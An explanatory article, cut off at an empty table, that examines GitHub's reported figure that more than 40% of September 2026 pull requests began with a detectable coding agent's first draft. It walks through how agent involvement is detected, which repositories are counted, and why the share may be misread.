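# GitHub's October 2026 figure that AI agents start 40% of pull requests

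## What GitHub reported, and the terms it uses

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where people store software and work on it together. In October 2025 it had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). On 28 October 2026, GitHub reported that more than 40% of pull requests on the site in September started with a coding agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project, which others can review, accept or reject. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in plain language and edits files, runs commands and prepares changes with little step-by-step direction.

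That percentage depends on several more technical terms, which are easiest to learn by following one small change through GitHub.

### One change, written by a person

A user of a free program that scales recipes might halve a recipe with three eggs and get one egg instead of one and a half. The program's files are in a repository, which is a project's folder together with the history of changes to it. The user copies the repository to her own computer and corrects the line that rounds the number down. She saves the correction as a commit, which is one saved set of changes in the project's history, with a short message about its purpose. Then she writes a test for the egg case and saves it as a second commit, with both commits still only on her computer.

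Next she uploads both commits to her own copy of the project on GitHub. This upload is called a push. A single push can carry several commits, as hers does, so GitHub's totals for pushes and commits differ. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives 17.9 billion pushes and 34.3 billion commits for the year to 30 September 2026, or nearly two commits per push.

The original program still has its bug. The user doesn't have permission to change it, so she opens a pull request, which shows her two commits to the project's maintainers (the people who look after it) and asks them to accept the changes. One maintainer reads the commits and asks her to test five eggs as well. She pushes a third commit, which GitHub adds to the same pull request. The maintainer then merges the pull request, which makes the changes part of the project. If the maintainer had rejected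 it, GitHub would still have counted it as opened, but not as merged.

### The same change, drafted by an agent

Now suppose the user tells a coding agent that half of three eggs should be one and a half, and never edits the code herself. The agent searches the files, finds the code that rounds the number, changes it, writes and runs a test, and saves the result in one or more commits.

Where the agent runs can affect who GitHub shows as having opened the pull request. A cloud agent works on a provider's servers, often under its own account, and can push the commits and open the pull request without further help. A local agent runs on the developer's machine and usually acts through the developer's account. The developer might read the draft, rename a variable and open the pull request by hand, and GitHub would then show her as having opened it.

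After that, the two stories are the same again. The maintainer reviews the proposal, asks about five eggs, and decides whether to merge it. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, stresses that an agent-started pull request goes through the same review and merge process as any other. The user may write the five-egg test herself, or throw out half of the agent's code before anyone else sees it, but the pull request still counts toward GitHub's figure because the agent wrote the first draft.

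Before coding agents, AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line or function that somebody was already typing. Zacchiroli (2026) dates agents as a category to the first half of 2025, names Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as examples, and describes them as autonomous enough to produce a complete pull request from a developer's description of the task. Zacchiroli puts Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant, among the older completion tools, but the Copilot brand now covers agents too. According to the account of GitHub's report in NEWSru.co.il's *Более 40% запросов в GitHub делают ИИ-агенты* (2026), 55% of Copilot's monthly users use agent features, up from 35% a year earlier. So if someone "used Copilot", you can no longer tell from that alone whether an agent was involved. A developer who accepts suggested lines and then opens a pull request has used AI, but no agent wrote the first draft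 in the plain meaning of those words.

### The claim

The figure comes from *Octoverse* (2026), the latest edition of GitHub's annual report on activity on its platform. GitHub released it on 28 October, the first day of Universe, its annual developer conference in San Francisco. On the page for *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, GitHub describes the Octoverse series as covering "open source and public software projects", but according to EconoTimes, the 2026 edition's activity totals generally include private repositories as well. The edition covers the "Octoverse year" from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

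EconoTimes, Rojas and NEWSru.co.il agree on the numbers that they take from the report:

- In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests began with an agent's first draft.
- In March 2026 the share was 17%.
- The September share amounts to 110 million pull requests, about six times the number in March.

If 110 million is more than 40% of the total, then the total for September was below 275 million. A sixth of 110 million gives a March count of about 18 million agent-started pull requests. Both results are inferred from rounded figures and should not be attributed to GitHub.

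The 40% figure covers only September. Rojas writes that the agents' share rose in every month measured, so the share for the whole Octoverse year is almost certainly lower, perhaps much lower. September was also an unusual month. EconoTimes reports that GitHub's engineering team separately counted 7.38 billion commits that month. If the team counts commits the same way the Octoverse report does, more than a fifth of the year's commits fell in September. The figure therefore doesn't support the claim that agents started 40% of GitHub's pull requests "in 2026" or "this year."

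Another mistake is to compare the 110 million with the 1.3 billion pull requests in the same coverage. The 1.3 billion are pull requests that maintainers merged over the whole Octoverse year, while the 110 million are those opened in a single month, whether or not they were merged. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger gives about 8%, but this isn't a meaningful share.

The figure also doesn't measure how much code agents wrote. A pull request that corrects one letter counts the same as one that replaces ten thousand lines. Rojas reports that GitHub counts pull requests whose first draft came from a detectable agent, and does not count lines. Agents could have written far less than 40% of September's new code, or far more. The closest evidence on size in the coverage is that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, against 79% of those without detected agent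 involvement. The 110 million are therefore unlikely to be mostly one-word corrections, but a change to several files can still be very short.

A lot of work also never goes through a pull request. Project owners can push commits directly, and someone working alone has little reason to open one. The September totals were 7.38 billion commits and fewer than 275 million pull requests, which is at least 26 commits per pull request, far more than in the egg example. Some pull requests do contain dozens of commits, but a large part of the 7.38 billion probably went in directly. The 40% figure doesn't cover those commits, and the agents' share of them could be higher or lower.

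GitHub has a commercial interest in the spread of agents because it sells Copilot. At the same conference, it launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses the AI model for each step of a coding task, and offered large customers every Copilot feature in return for paid AI credits (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). The data are internal, and outsiders cannot fully repeat the count because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories.

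None of this makes the figure false. According to EconoTimes, Jay Parikh, an executive vice president at Microsoft, told the Universe audience that "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters". By that standard, the 40% figure settles little, because it describes only how pull requests begin. Separate figures cover whether maintainers accept them.

### Who started what

The coverage gives the same numbers but uses different verbs. EconoTimes and Rojas both write that the pull requests began or started with an agent's "first draft", while the Russian text at NEWSru.co.il says they were opened with a draft that an AI agent had prepared. The word "draft" very probably comes from GitHub, since three outlets in two languages are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The title of GitHub's report also keeps people as the subject, with the words "developers build with agents".

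The headlines mostly omit the draft and give the agent a larger role. Constantin's reads "agents start 40% of pull requests", which also omits "more than". In Rojas's, agents "opened" 110 million pull requests. The NEWSru.co.il headline, in translation, says AI agents "make" more than 40% of requests on GitHub, although the article itself uses the more careful wording. *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026), a Hungarian report from HardverFokusz.hu on the growth of GitHub's infrastructure, says simply that "AI" started them.

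These are different claims, as the recipe program shows. "First draft" describes where the proposed code came from, but not who had the idea, revised the code or sent it in.

"Opened" refers to creating the pull request on GitHub. If the user's local agent fixes the rounding and she then opens the pull request herself, an agent wrote the first draft but did not open the pull request. A person can also write the code and have an agent submit it. So the number of pull requests that agents opened could be higher or lower than 110 million, and we can't tell by how much from the "first draft" wording.

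"Start" is looser. GitHub uses it to mean that the agent's text came first, but most readers will also take it to mean that the agent took the initiative. In the egg example, the user took the initiative when she noticed the bug and described it. Rojas's article also opens with a developer who types an instruction and walks away. If a developer instead sets an agent to run on a schedule, with no new request each time, "the agent started it" is closer to the ordinary meaning. GitHub's percentage combines both cases.

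"Make" is the strongest term. It suggests that the agent did the whole job, including any work between the first draft and the merge, which the figure doesn't cover. Rojas makes an even stronger claim by calling this "the default way software gets written" on the platform. But even in September, agents drafted fewer than half of the pull requests that GitHub could classify, and code can also enter a project without a pull request.

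The Hungarian version is wrong in a different way because it refers to AI in general rather than to agents. Under that wording, the 40% would include pull requests full of accepted Copilot suggestions. If GitHub counted every kind of AI assistance, the share would presumably be much higher.

GitHub compares agent-started pull requests with the rest, which Rojas describes as pull requests "without detected agent involvement". Involvement seems to cover more than writing a first draft. If the user wrote the rounding fix herself and used an agent only for the five-egg test, it is not clear which group her pull request would belong to. Some agents also go undetected, so GitHub treats its figures as a lower bound, according to both Rojas and NEWSru.co.il.

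GitHub reported in October 2026 that more than 40% of pull requests opened on its platform that September began with a first draft from an AI agent that GitHub could detect. A careful citation includes the month and the qualifiers about first drafts and detection.

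## How a pull request is recognised as started by an agent

GitHub reportedly counts a pull request as started by an agent if an agent wrote the first draft and GitHub could detect that agent. GitHub can't observe developers as they work, so it has to rely on traces in the pull request, the commits or its own records. Rojas, EconoTimes and NEWSru.co.il don't report which traces it uses, how it classifies a pull request with both human and agent commits, whether it considers commits added after the pull request is opened, or how often it misclassifies one.

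Rojas's explanation of how agents work begins with the agent configuration file, a file in a repository that sets up or instructs a coding agent. GitHub probably doesn't identify agent-started pull requests by looking for this file, or at least not by that alone. The file applies to the whole repository, so it shows only that somebody has set up an agent there. A maintainer of the recipe program could add one on Monday and still fix the egg bug by hand on Tuesday. According to EconoTimes, GitHub uses the file to sort the year's new repositories into two groups.

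### The traces that agents leave

The most obvious trace of an agent is the account that opened the pull request. Anyone can count the public pull requests that cloud agents open under their own accounts. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* reports 88,943 from Copilot, 2,847 from Cognition's Devin and 2,550 from Google's Jules over a 30-day period. GitHub's September figure is more than a thousand times their total. Private repositories and a few months of growth can hardly explain a gap that large, so GitHub almost certainly uses other traces as well.

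Two studies of commits suggest how much a search for agents' accounts misses. In *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026), a blog post about a census of 180 million repositories, such a search found 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found 17,279 commits with an explicit sign of AI in about 1,800 repositories. Only 4,651 of those had an agent's own identity attached, and the other 12,628 had just a declaration that AI had helped.

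Declarations like these are usually in the commit itself. Git, the program that records commits, stores an author for each one, and the commit message can credit others. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used a list of traces from more than 50 agents. Many agents add a co-author line, which credits the agent as a second author after the developer. Less often, the agent is listed as the author. Some also add a separate line, such as "Generated by: Claude". The format varies, including the capitalisation, so a search for one exact spelling will miss some commits.

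Aider, another coding agent, adds its name in brackets after the developer's, according to *The Invisible Agent Problem* (2026), a second post about the same census. Other tools declare their involvement in a git note, a comment stored separately from the commit. The count in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* leaves out git notes because an ordinary copy of a repository doesn't include them.

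The pull request itself can also contain traces of an agent. Its commits come from a branch, a named line of work kept apart from the project's main version, and some agents start their branch names with a fixed prefix. Some also put standard text in the description. Amplifying, which runs a public index of coding agents, finds Claude Code's pull requests by searching for such text, according to its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The choice of trace can greatly change the count. The 180-million-repository census found only 5,137 pull request traces for Claude Code in total, while Amplifying's text search found about 18,800 a week as early as December 2025.

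GitHub also has records that outsiders lack. A program acts on GitHub through an app or an access token (a key that stands in for a password), and GitHub can tell which app it was. According to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026), customers' usage reports now list partner agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately, each with a stable ID. The token is less useful for identifying a local agent. If the agent in the egg example pushes with the user's own token, the upload can look much the same to GitHub as an upload of code she typed herself.

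GitHub also has session records for Copilot, which log what the agent did during a task. AInauten's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* reports that some large customers can now get this data for their own Copilot agents, including those that run outside GitHub's cloud. But only GitHub could use the records to count Copilot's work across the whole platform. It has nothing comparable for a rival's agent that runs on somebody's laptop, so it probably detects Copilot's work better than that of other agents.

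If every explicit trace is missing, an agent can only be guessed from style. *Agentic Very Much* (2026) describes a study by Ghaleb that used 41 features of 33,580 pull requests to tell five agents apart, with an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of cases the method finds.) The style of the commit messages was more useful than the code for identifying the agent. Telling an agent from a person is a different problem, though, and the post gives an accuracy of roughly 60% once the co-author lines are gone. A method that is wrong that often would be a poor basis for a lower bound. The phrase "detectable agent" also suggests explicit traces more than guesswork, though two words are weak evidence.

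### What five agents leave by default

The table below is based on GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Robbes and colleagues, and Amplifying's *Methodology*. One of the Codex settings comes from *Agentic Very Much*. Cursor is a code editor with agents built in.

| Agent | Default traces | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Own account; Copilot as commit author; link to the session log | No off switch in GitHub's announcement |
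| Claude Code | Co-author line in commits; standard text in pull requests | A setting turns off the commit traces |
| Codex | In the cloud, task metadata and a branch prefix; locally, a co-author line (disputed) | The prefix; an empty setting removes the co-author line |
| Cursor | Marks on pull requests from its cloud agents; marks on many other commits since early 2026 | Teams can switch attribution off |
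| Devin | Own account | No off switch in Amplifying's description |

Copilot's cloud agent should be the easiest to recognise. It reverses the usual credits: Copilot is the author of each commit, and the person who set the task is the co-author. It also signs every commit, as GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains, which lets GitHub verify that the commit really came from the agent. (Older announcements call the same product "Copilot coding agent". GitHub had renamed it by April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent fields added to usage metrics* (2026).)

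Outsiders can still miscount the pull requests that agents start. Under a change that GitHub announced in June 2026, a search for one person's pull requests also returns those that Copilot opened on that person's behalf. GitHub planned to extend this in July to the interfaces that researchers' programs use, according to its *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). GitHub's new dashboard names the author as the user "with Copilot". A researcher who treats every result of such a search as human work will misclassify the ones that Copilot opened.

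Amplifying's figures for late November 2026 may have a larger problem of this kind. They show the Copilot agent's public pull requests falling 99% in four weeks, to 170 a week, and those from Jules falling almost 100%, to 9. Two rival products are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month, and NEWSru.co.il reports that use of GitHub's cloud agent grew by 230% over the year. Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real, but it is more likely that the traces changed or that Amplifying's search stopped finding them, although the date doesn't fit the July change. Something similar happened in November 2025, when an earlier trace of Codex disappeared and Codex briefly looked absent until Amplifying found a replacement.

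The sources disagree about whether Codex signs its commits. According to *Agentic Very Much*, the command-line version, which runs on the developer's machine, adds a co-author line by default. Amplifying lists Codex as an agent that does not sign its commits and describes its local work as largely invisible. The census, which found 814,522 pull request traces for Codex and only 843 commit traces, fits Amplifying's account better. This may be partly because developers often let Codex edit the files and then make the commit themselves, which leaves no co-author line. According to *The Invisible Agent Problem*, the only trace in that case is usually a configuration file. The co-author default could also be newer than most of the data.

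Cursor was already widely used when it began signing its commits. Amplifying found almost no signed Cursor commits before February 2026 and then roughly a million a month during the spring. The jump came from the new signatures rather than a sudden rise in use, since Cursor's earlier work had looked like the developer's own.

### Six cases

Suppose someone reports the egg bug as an issue, which is an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot's cloud agent, which writes the fix and opens a pull request. GitHub almost certainly counts this pull request, because the agent wrote the first draft, its name is on the commits, and GitHub runs the agent itself. *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) describes a recent change to release notes, which now name the developer "with" Copilot instead of Copilot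 alone. There's no sign that this change affects the count.

The second case is a local agent that writes the fix, commits it and opens the pull request under the user's name, so the account doesn't show that an agent was involved. Claude Code's default settings leave a co-author line in the commit and text in the description, and GitHub would probably count the pull request. If the user has turned off the commit traces and rewritten the description, GitHub would probably miss it, even though the agent still wrote the first draft.

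Amplifying also warns that squash merges lose traces. In a squash merge, the maintainer combines all of an accepted pull request's commits into one, and the co-author lines may not survive in the project's history. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts from that history, but it should matter much less to GitHub, because the original commits stay on the pull request's own page.

Jellyfish, a software company that measures AI use at its customers, counts a pull request as agent-generated if an agent's account opened it or if it contains a commit whose committing user is an agent. A pull request that a person opened therefore counts if an agent made the commits. GitHub probably also counts such a pull request as started by an agent if the agent's commits came first.

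Jellyfish's rule would miss many pull requests that credit the agent in a co-author line, because the committing user is still the developer. Two counts of the same pull requests could therefore differ widely even if both were done correctly.

In the fourth case, the user fixes the bug by hand and asks an agent only to write the description. The agent may add its standard text, and a text search would then count a pull request in which a person wrote all the code. Similarly, a developer can tell a local agent to commit her finished work, and the agent may add its co-author line to code it didn't help write. GitHub shouldn't count either pull request under the ordinary meaning of "first draft", but it might, because the trace is genuine and doesn't show what the agent did.

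In the fifth case, a person writes the pull request. The maintainer asks about five eggs, and the user tags Copilot in a comment so that it adds the missing test. Tagging is an ordinary way to start a Copilot session, according to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active Copilot coding agent users* (2026). The agent has contributed to the pull request, but it didn't write the first draft.

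Whether GitHub counts the five-egg pull request as agent-started depends on how it sorts pull requests for its comparison. If the only two groups are agent-started and "without detected agent involvement", this pull request must be in the first, because an agent was involved and GitHub could detect it. The 40% would then include human drafts that an agent later repaired. Alternatively, GitHub may put pull requests that a human drafted and an agent helped with in a third group, and leave that group out of the comparison. The news accounts are consistent with both possibilities.

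Counting reviews would make the difference much larger. Several agents also comment on other people's pull requests, and Star History lists 19,953 reviews by Devin, about seven times the number of pull requests it opened. If any activity from an agent's account counted, most of Devin's total could be pull requests it had only reviewed. GitHub is unlikely to have made this mistake with its own product. In its customer reports, GitHub (2026) gives separate figures for pull requests that Copilot's agent created and those that Copilot reviewed.

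The last case is an automation that runs without a new request each time. GitHub's staff have built several. Hyrax's *GitHub's agents refactor its code. Humans merged 79%* (2026) describes one that looks each weekday for the largest file above a certain size and proposes a way to split it. GitHub says customers can also set Copilot's cloud agent to run whenever somebody comments on an issue or a pull request. The agent writes the first draft in these cases, so they belong in the count.

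GitHub may have trouble recognising some pull requests started by agents. An agent that runs inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, may open its pull request under a general Actions account that ordinary scripts also use. If GitHub excluded that account, it would miss the agents' pull requests, but if it counted everything from it, it would include pull requests from scripts that involve no AI. The session record or commit messages could show which pull requests came from agents, if GitHub checks them.

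### Whether the lower bound holds

GitHub calls its figures a lower bound because some agents go undetected, which is surely true. Amplifying can't find a countable public trace for 12 of the 34 agents it tracks, and the other 22 leave none when a developer switches attribution off or commits the agent's work by hand. But the figures are a lower bound only if GitHub misses agent-started pull requests more often than it wrongly counts others as agent-started.

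If agents drafted 50 of 100 pull requests, and GitHub recognised 40 of those but also counted 5 human drafts by mistake, it would report 45, which is below the true number. With 15 such mistakes it would report 55, so the "lower bound" would be too high even though GitHub had missed 10 agent drafts.

The available error rates suggest that mistakes are few. Robbes and colleagues checked samples by hand and found false positive rates between 0.25% and 2%, depending on the kind of trace, according to Amplifying. At 2%, about 2.2 million of GitHub's 110 million would be wrongly attributed to agents, and missed agents could easily offset these errors. But such checks test only whether an agent left the trace, not whether it wrote the first draft. The pull request with an agent's description and a person's code would pass, as would the one in which Copilot added the five-egg test.

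GitHub might also count an agent's work twice. Teams often open a pull request simply to move finished work from one branch to another, for instance just before a release. If an agent wrote some of the commits weeks earlier, its co-author lines will appear in the new pull request too. That pull request contains no new work, so it isn't clear that anyone "started" it in the relevant sense.

Even if GitHub rarely makes such mistakes, the lower bound holds only for some meanings of "started". It is safest if "started" means that an agent had any part in the pull request. Writing the description or making a late fix would then count, so most of the mistakes above would no longer be mistakes, while undetected agents would still be missing from the count. The lower bound probably also holds if "started" means that an agent wrote the first draft of the code, which seems to be what GitHub intends.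 Under that meaning, GitHub probably misses many more pull requests than it wrongly counts, unless it counts every pull request that an agent touched at any stage.

The claim that agents start 40% of pull requests doesn't hold if "started" means that the agent opened the pull request. GitHub's figure can include pull requests that contain an agent's code but that people opened themselves. There may be very many of these, since few pull requests come from agents' own accounts. The claim is even further off if "started" means that the agent took the initiative. Only automations come close to doing that, so the share of pull requests that agents started in this sense is probably far below 40%.

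Even if each figure is a lower bound, the increase from 17% to more than 40% may overstate the true rise. Suppose, for illustration, that agents drafted 30% of pull requests in March and 45% in September, and that GitHub detected just over half of them in March but nine in ten in September. GitHub would report 17% and about 41%. Both figures would be too low, but the reported rise of 24 points would be well above the true rise of 15. Detection may well have improved during those months. According to EconoTimes, GitHub names the spread of cloud execution as one of several reasons why activity picked up around June, and cloud agents tend to leave clearer traces than local ones. A developer who switched from an unmarked local agent to a cloud agent that summer would have added to GitHub's count without using agents any more than before.

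## Which agents and repositories are in the count

The news coverage doesn't fully explain which repositories GitHub counted. They must include private ones, because agents started 110 million pull requests in September, more than GitHub's public repositories could have supplied.

### Public and private repositories

EconoTimes says the activity totals in GitHub's 2026 report "generally" include private repositories, but none of the outlets specify whether the 40% share is an exception. The 2025 report doesn't settle the question, because its metrics covered only public activity unless otherwise noted.

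Outside data strongly suggest that GitHub's count includes pull requests in private repositories. Amplifying's tracker, *Agent Trends*, shows about 207,000 public pull requests with Claude Code's marks on 31 October 2026, or 19.8% of all public pull requests that day. That implies roughly 1.05 million public pull requests in a day, or about 31 million in a 30-day month. The day was a Saturday, when many developers are off work, so suppose the real monthly number is twice as high, at 63 million. Even if agents had started all of them, the total would still be 47 million short of GitHub's September figure.

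If GitHub's total for September was a little under 275 million, public repositories supplied roughly a tenth to a quarter of it, based on the same numbers. This estimate relies on one day in October and on Amplifying's estimates, but those would have to be badly wrong for public repositories to have supplied most of the total. The 40% therefore mostly describes private code, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the agents' share of open source pull requests.

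### Forks, spam, deleted repositories and company servers

Neither the outlets nor the methodology in GitHub's 2025 report mentions how GitHub treats these, though some of the answers are fairly easy to guess.

A fork is a user's own copy of a project on GitHub. The user in the egg example pushed her commits to a fork, but her pull request belongs to the original project, so GitHub would count it even if it left out forks. The count would miss only the pull requests that people open inside their own forks, perhaps to try out an agent before sending changes to the maintainers.

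It is harder to tell whether the count includes spam and deleted repositories. Somebody might let an agent build an app in early September, merge a dozen pull requests and delete the repository by the end of the month. A count from a running log of events would include those pull requests, but a count of what still existed in October would not. The same goes for spam that GitHub removed after a few days.

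Whether the count includes spam and throwaway work could matter if agents started most of it. For the share to fall from 40% to 35%, GitHub would have to remove about 21 million pull requests, all started by agents. That is almost a fifth of the 110 million that agents started, which seems like a lot, but nobody outside GitHub can rule it out.

The count almost certainly leaves out pull requests on GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that organisations install on their own machines, because the pull requests stay on those machines. It also leaves out projects hosted by GitHub's competitors, so the 40% isn't a share of the world's pull requests. Organisations that run their own servers may be slower to adopt agents, though this is a guess. If they are, the share across all users of GitHub's software would be lower.

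### Which agents GitHub counts

None of the outlets list the agents that GitHub can detect, so it is unclear from their reports whether the figure covers only Copilot, which GitHub sells.

The 40% figure almost certainly includes agents other than GitHub's own Copilot. In its 2025 report, GitHub said Copilot's cloud agent opened more than a million pull requests between May and September 2025, or a little over 200,000 a month. Use of the cloud agent then grew by 230% in a year, according to NEWSru.co.il. If its pull requests grew at the same rate, it would now open about 700,000 a month, less than 1% of the 110 million that agents start. The 2025 number may leave out private repositories, but even ten times as many pull requests would be only about 6%. To make up the difference, the Copilot agents that run on developers' machines would have to start well over a hundred million pull requests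 a month, more than 100 times the estimate for the cloud agent.

GitHub also works directly with the makers of rival agents through Agent HQ, which lets outside agents plug into GitHub. Particle.news' *GitHub Octoverse*, a news summary from the time of the 2025 report, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Cognition. GitHub should have records of any agent that works through Agent HQ. Cursor isn't on that list, but it marks many of its commits. So the count very probably includes Claude Code, Codex, Jules, Cursor and Devin, although no outlet confirms any of them.

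The coverage doesn't break the figure down by agent either. The nearest substitute is *Agent Trends*, which covers only public pull requests with a recognisable mark. The table shows its figures for the week to 25 October 2026 and each agent's share of the six-agent total, calculated from those figures.

| Agent | Public pull requests in the week | Share of the six | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
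| Claude Code | 1.6 million | 76% | Estimate |
| Codex | 334,000 | 16% | Estimate |
| Cursor | 128,000 | 6% | Estimate |
| Jules | 27,021 | 1.3% | Exact |
| Copilot cloud agent | 12,966 | 0.6% | Exact |
| Devin | 8,709 | 0.4% | Exact |

There are two problems with applying these shares to GitHub's figure to conclude that Claude Code started 84 million pull requests in September.

The ranking of agents depends heavily on the counting method. LogicStar's tracker counts only 17,009 pull requests for Claude Code, against 320,077 for Copilot, 204,823 for Cursor and 24,337 for Devin. That puts Claude Code behind Devin, while another count puts it far ahead of every other agent. The two counts may cover different periods, but LogicStar probably also looks for traces that Claude Code seldom leaves, since it usually works through the developer's own account.

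The other problem is that companies may use different agents in their private repositories than people use in public ones. In *Agent Trends*, the Copilot agent's public pull requests fell by 22% at weekends between May and October, while Claude Code's rose by about 1%. Amplifying takes the weekend drop as a sign of business use. If that's right, Copilot may well have a larger share in private repositories than the 0.6% in the table, but there is no way to tell how much larger.

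### What the Copilot usage figures add

NEWSru.co.il reports that 55% of Copilot's monthly users use agent features, up from 35% a year earlier, and that use of the cloud agent rose 230%. Both figures measure Copilot use and are easily confused with the share of pull requests that agents start.

The 55% is a share of Copilot users, so a developer who tries an agent once in September counts the same as one who gives it forty tasks a day. Some of these people never open a pull request, for instance because they ask the agent to explain a file or because they push its work directly. A developer who has moved from Copilot to Claude Code isn't counted. We therefore can't infer anything about the 40% from the 55%.

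The coverage gives neither a starting number nor a unit for the 230% rise in use of Copilot's cloud agent, so "use" could refer to users, tasks or pull requests. Whichever it means, the rise is much slower than that of agent-started pull requests overall, which grew about sixfold in six months. Either other agents grew faster than Copilot's, or GitHub got better at detecting them, or both.

### Dependabot

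Most programs rely on code that other people maintain, called dependencies. The recipe program might use somebody else's code for handling fractions. When a new version of that code comes out, GitHub's Dependabot can open a pull request that updates the recipe program to use it. Nobody has to ask for each update, so Dependabot starts pull requests in a fuller sense than most coding agents do. But it follows fixed rules and can't take a task in plain language, so it isn't a coding agent.

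In its 2025 report, GitHub counted 40.15 million pull requests opened by Dependabot, of which projects merged 14.17 million. In the 2026 Octoverse year, projects reportedly merged more than 30 million Dependabot pull requests. The 40% might be quite different if GitHub treated all of these as the work of agents or left them out altogether.

Counting Dependabot differently would change the 40% share only slightly. The coverage doesn't give a Dependabot figure for September, so this estimate assumes that it opened 5 million pull requests that month, somewhat more than the 3 to 4 million a month in the 2025 report. It also assumes that the total was 275 million, and that Dependabot's pull requests were in that total but not among the 110 million started by agents. The share is then 110 out of 275, or 40%. If GitHub excluded Dependabot's pull requests from the total, the share would be 110 out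 of 270, or about 40.7%. If it counted them as agent-started instead, the share would be 115 out of 275, or about 41.8%.

Five million could be too low. In 2025, projects merged about 35% of the pull requests that Dependabot opened. At that rate, 30 million merged pull requests would mean about 85 million opened in the year, or 7 million a month. The two results would then be 41.0% and 42.5%, which is still a small change.

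Excluding Dependabot would lower the share only if GitHub had counted it among the agents. If Dependabot opened 5 million pull requests, as originally assumed, removing them from both numbers would leave 105 million out of 270 million, or 38.9%, which is below the reported "more than 40%". This is unlikely, because the coverage consistently refers to drafts by AI agents.

GitHub may also have removed Dependabot before calculating the figure. Its 2025 methodology filters out bots and automation "where identifiable", based partly on how GitHub labels their accounts. But applied strictly, such a filter would also remove Copilot's cloud agent, which has its own account. GitHub must have either made an exception for coding agents or not used the filter for this figure.

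### Why the share can differ from that of a typical project

GitHub's percentage gives every pull request the same weight, so a repository with 500 pull requests in September counts 500 times as much as a repository with one. GitHub has at least 630 million projects and had fewer than 275 million pull requests in September, so more than half of the projects had none that month and don't affect the percentage.

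Suppose a small platform has eleven projects. Ten are established, like the recipe program, and had six pull requests each in September. Agents started one pull request in each of five of these projects, and people started the rest. The eleventh project is a meal planner that somebody began in August and builds almost entirely with agents.

| Projects | Pull requests in each | Agent-started in each | Share in each |
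|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new meal planner | 40 | 35 | 88% |
| 5 established projects | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 5 established projects | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| **Whole platform** | **100 in total** | **40 in total** | **40%** |

Agents start 40% of the platform's pull requests, but a project picked at random would most likely have a share of 17% or zero. The median project, the middle one when all eleven are ranked by share, has 17%. If the owner of the meal planner took October off and everyone else carried on as before, the platform's share would drop to 5 out of 60, or about 8%, which would look as though developers in general had turned away from agents.

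Something similar, on a far larger scale, may explain part of GitHub's figure. From June 2026, newly created repositories reportedly supplied about 55% of all commits on GitHub. Agents also seem to be more common in new repositories. Altered Craft's *AI Agent Adoption in Public GitHub Repositories* found signs of agents in 13.7% of the public repositories created in 2025, against 4.3% of older ones.

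Among the repositories created during the 2026 Octoverse year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one, as both EconoTimes and Rojas report. A small group can dominate at that rate. If 13.7% of the new repositories had such a file, they would supply about 56% of all the commits in new repositories. (The 13.7% comes from an earlier year and from public repositories only, so this is an illustration.)

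The eightfold difference doesn't show that agents cause people to commit more. According to Rojas, GitHub itself calls it a correlation. People who set up an agent probably have a serious project in mind, whereas many new repositories are homework or experiments that their owners soon abandon. A team may also add the file because its project has already become busy. A few repositories in which agents commit around the clock could also raise the average enough to account for much of the difference.

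New repositories whose owners push every commit directly don't affect the 40%. But a cloud agent normally delivers its work as a pull request, even to somebody who works alone. If the owner of the meal planner switched from typing code to using a cloud agent, the project might go from no pull requests to 40 a month. So agents may have brought many personal projects into the count.

The measured share is lower in established projects. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of critical open-source software. Agents were co-authors of 2% of pull requests in these repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, whereas GitHub's platform-wide share had already reached 17% in March. Part of the gap may exist because the 2% and 10% figures include only pull requests that name an agent as a co-author.

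GitHub's 2025 report seems to suggest the opposite. It compared public repositories in which Copilot's cloud agent had opened at least one pull request with a random sample in which it hadn't, and found that the first group was older, larger and had more stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). GitHub took this as a sign that teams weren't using the agent only on throwaway projects. But a random sample of GitHub repositories is mostly tiny, abandoned ones, and almost any project with a pull request would look established beside them. The comparison also shows only where the agent had been used at least once, not where it opened most of its pull requests.

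The weighting could have the opposite effect in private repositories, which probably supply most of the count. A few very large companies that restrict agents could open millions of pull requests by hand and lower the agents' share across the platform below their share in the typical private project. GitHub could settle this by publishing the median share among repositories with at least a few pull requests in September, preferably with separate figures for public and private ones.

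## How the figure compares with GitHub's earlier figures

GitHub compares September 2026 with only one earlier month, March, when agents started 17% of pull requests. The only figures for earlier dates are ones that GitHub and others published before the 2026 report, and several of them measure something else.

### Earlier counts of agents' pull requests

The oldest figure, from GitHub's 2025 report, is more than a million pull requests between May and September 2025. It covers only Copilot's cloud agent, and perhaps only public repositories.

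Two later numbers cover AI agents in general. According to the website Claw Times, agents opened roughly 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. Claw Times credits The Information, a technology news outlet, but took the numbers from another site, Quasa, so they are third-hand.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
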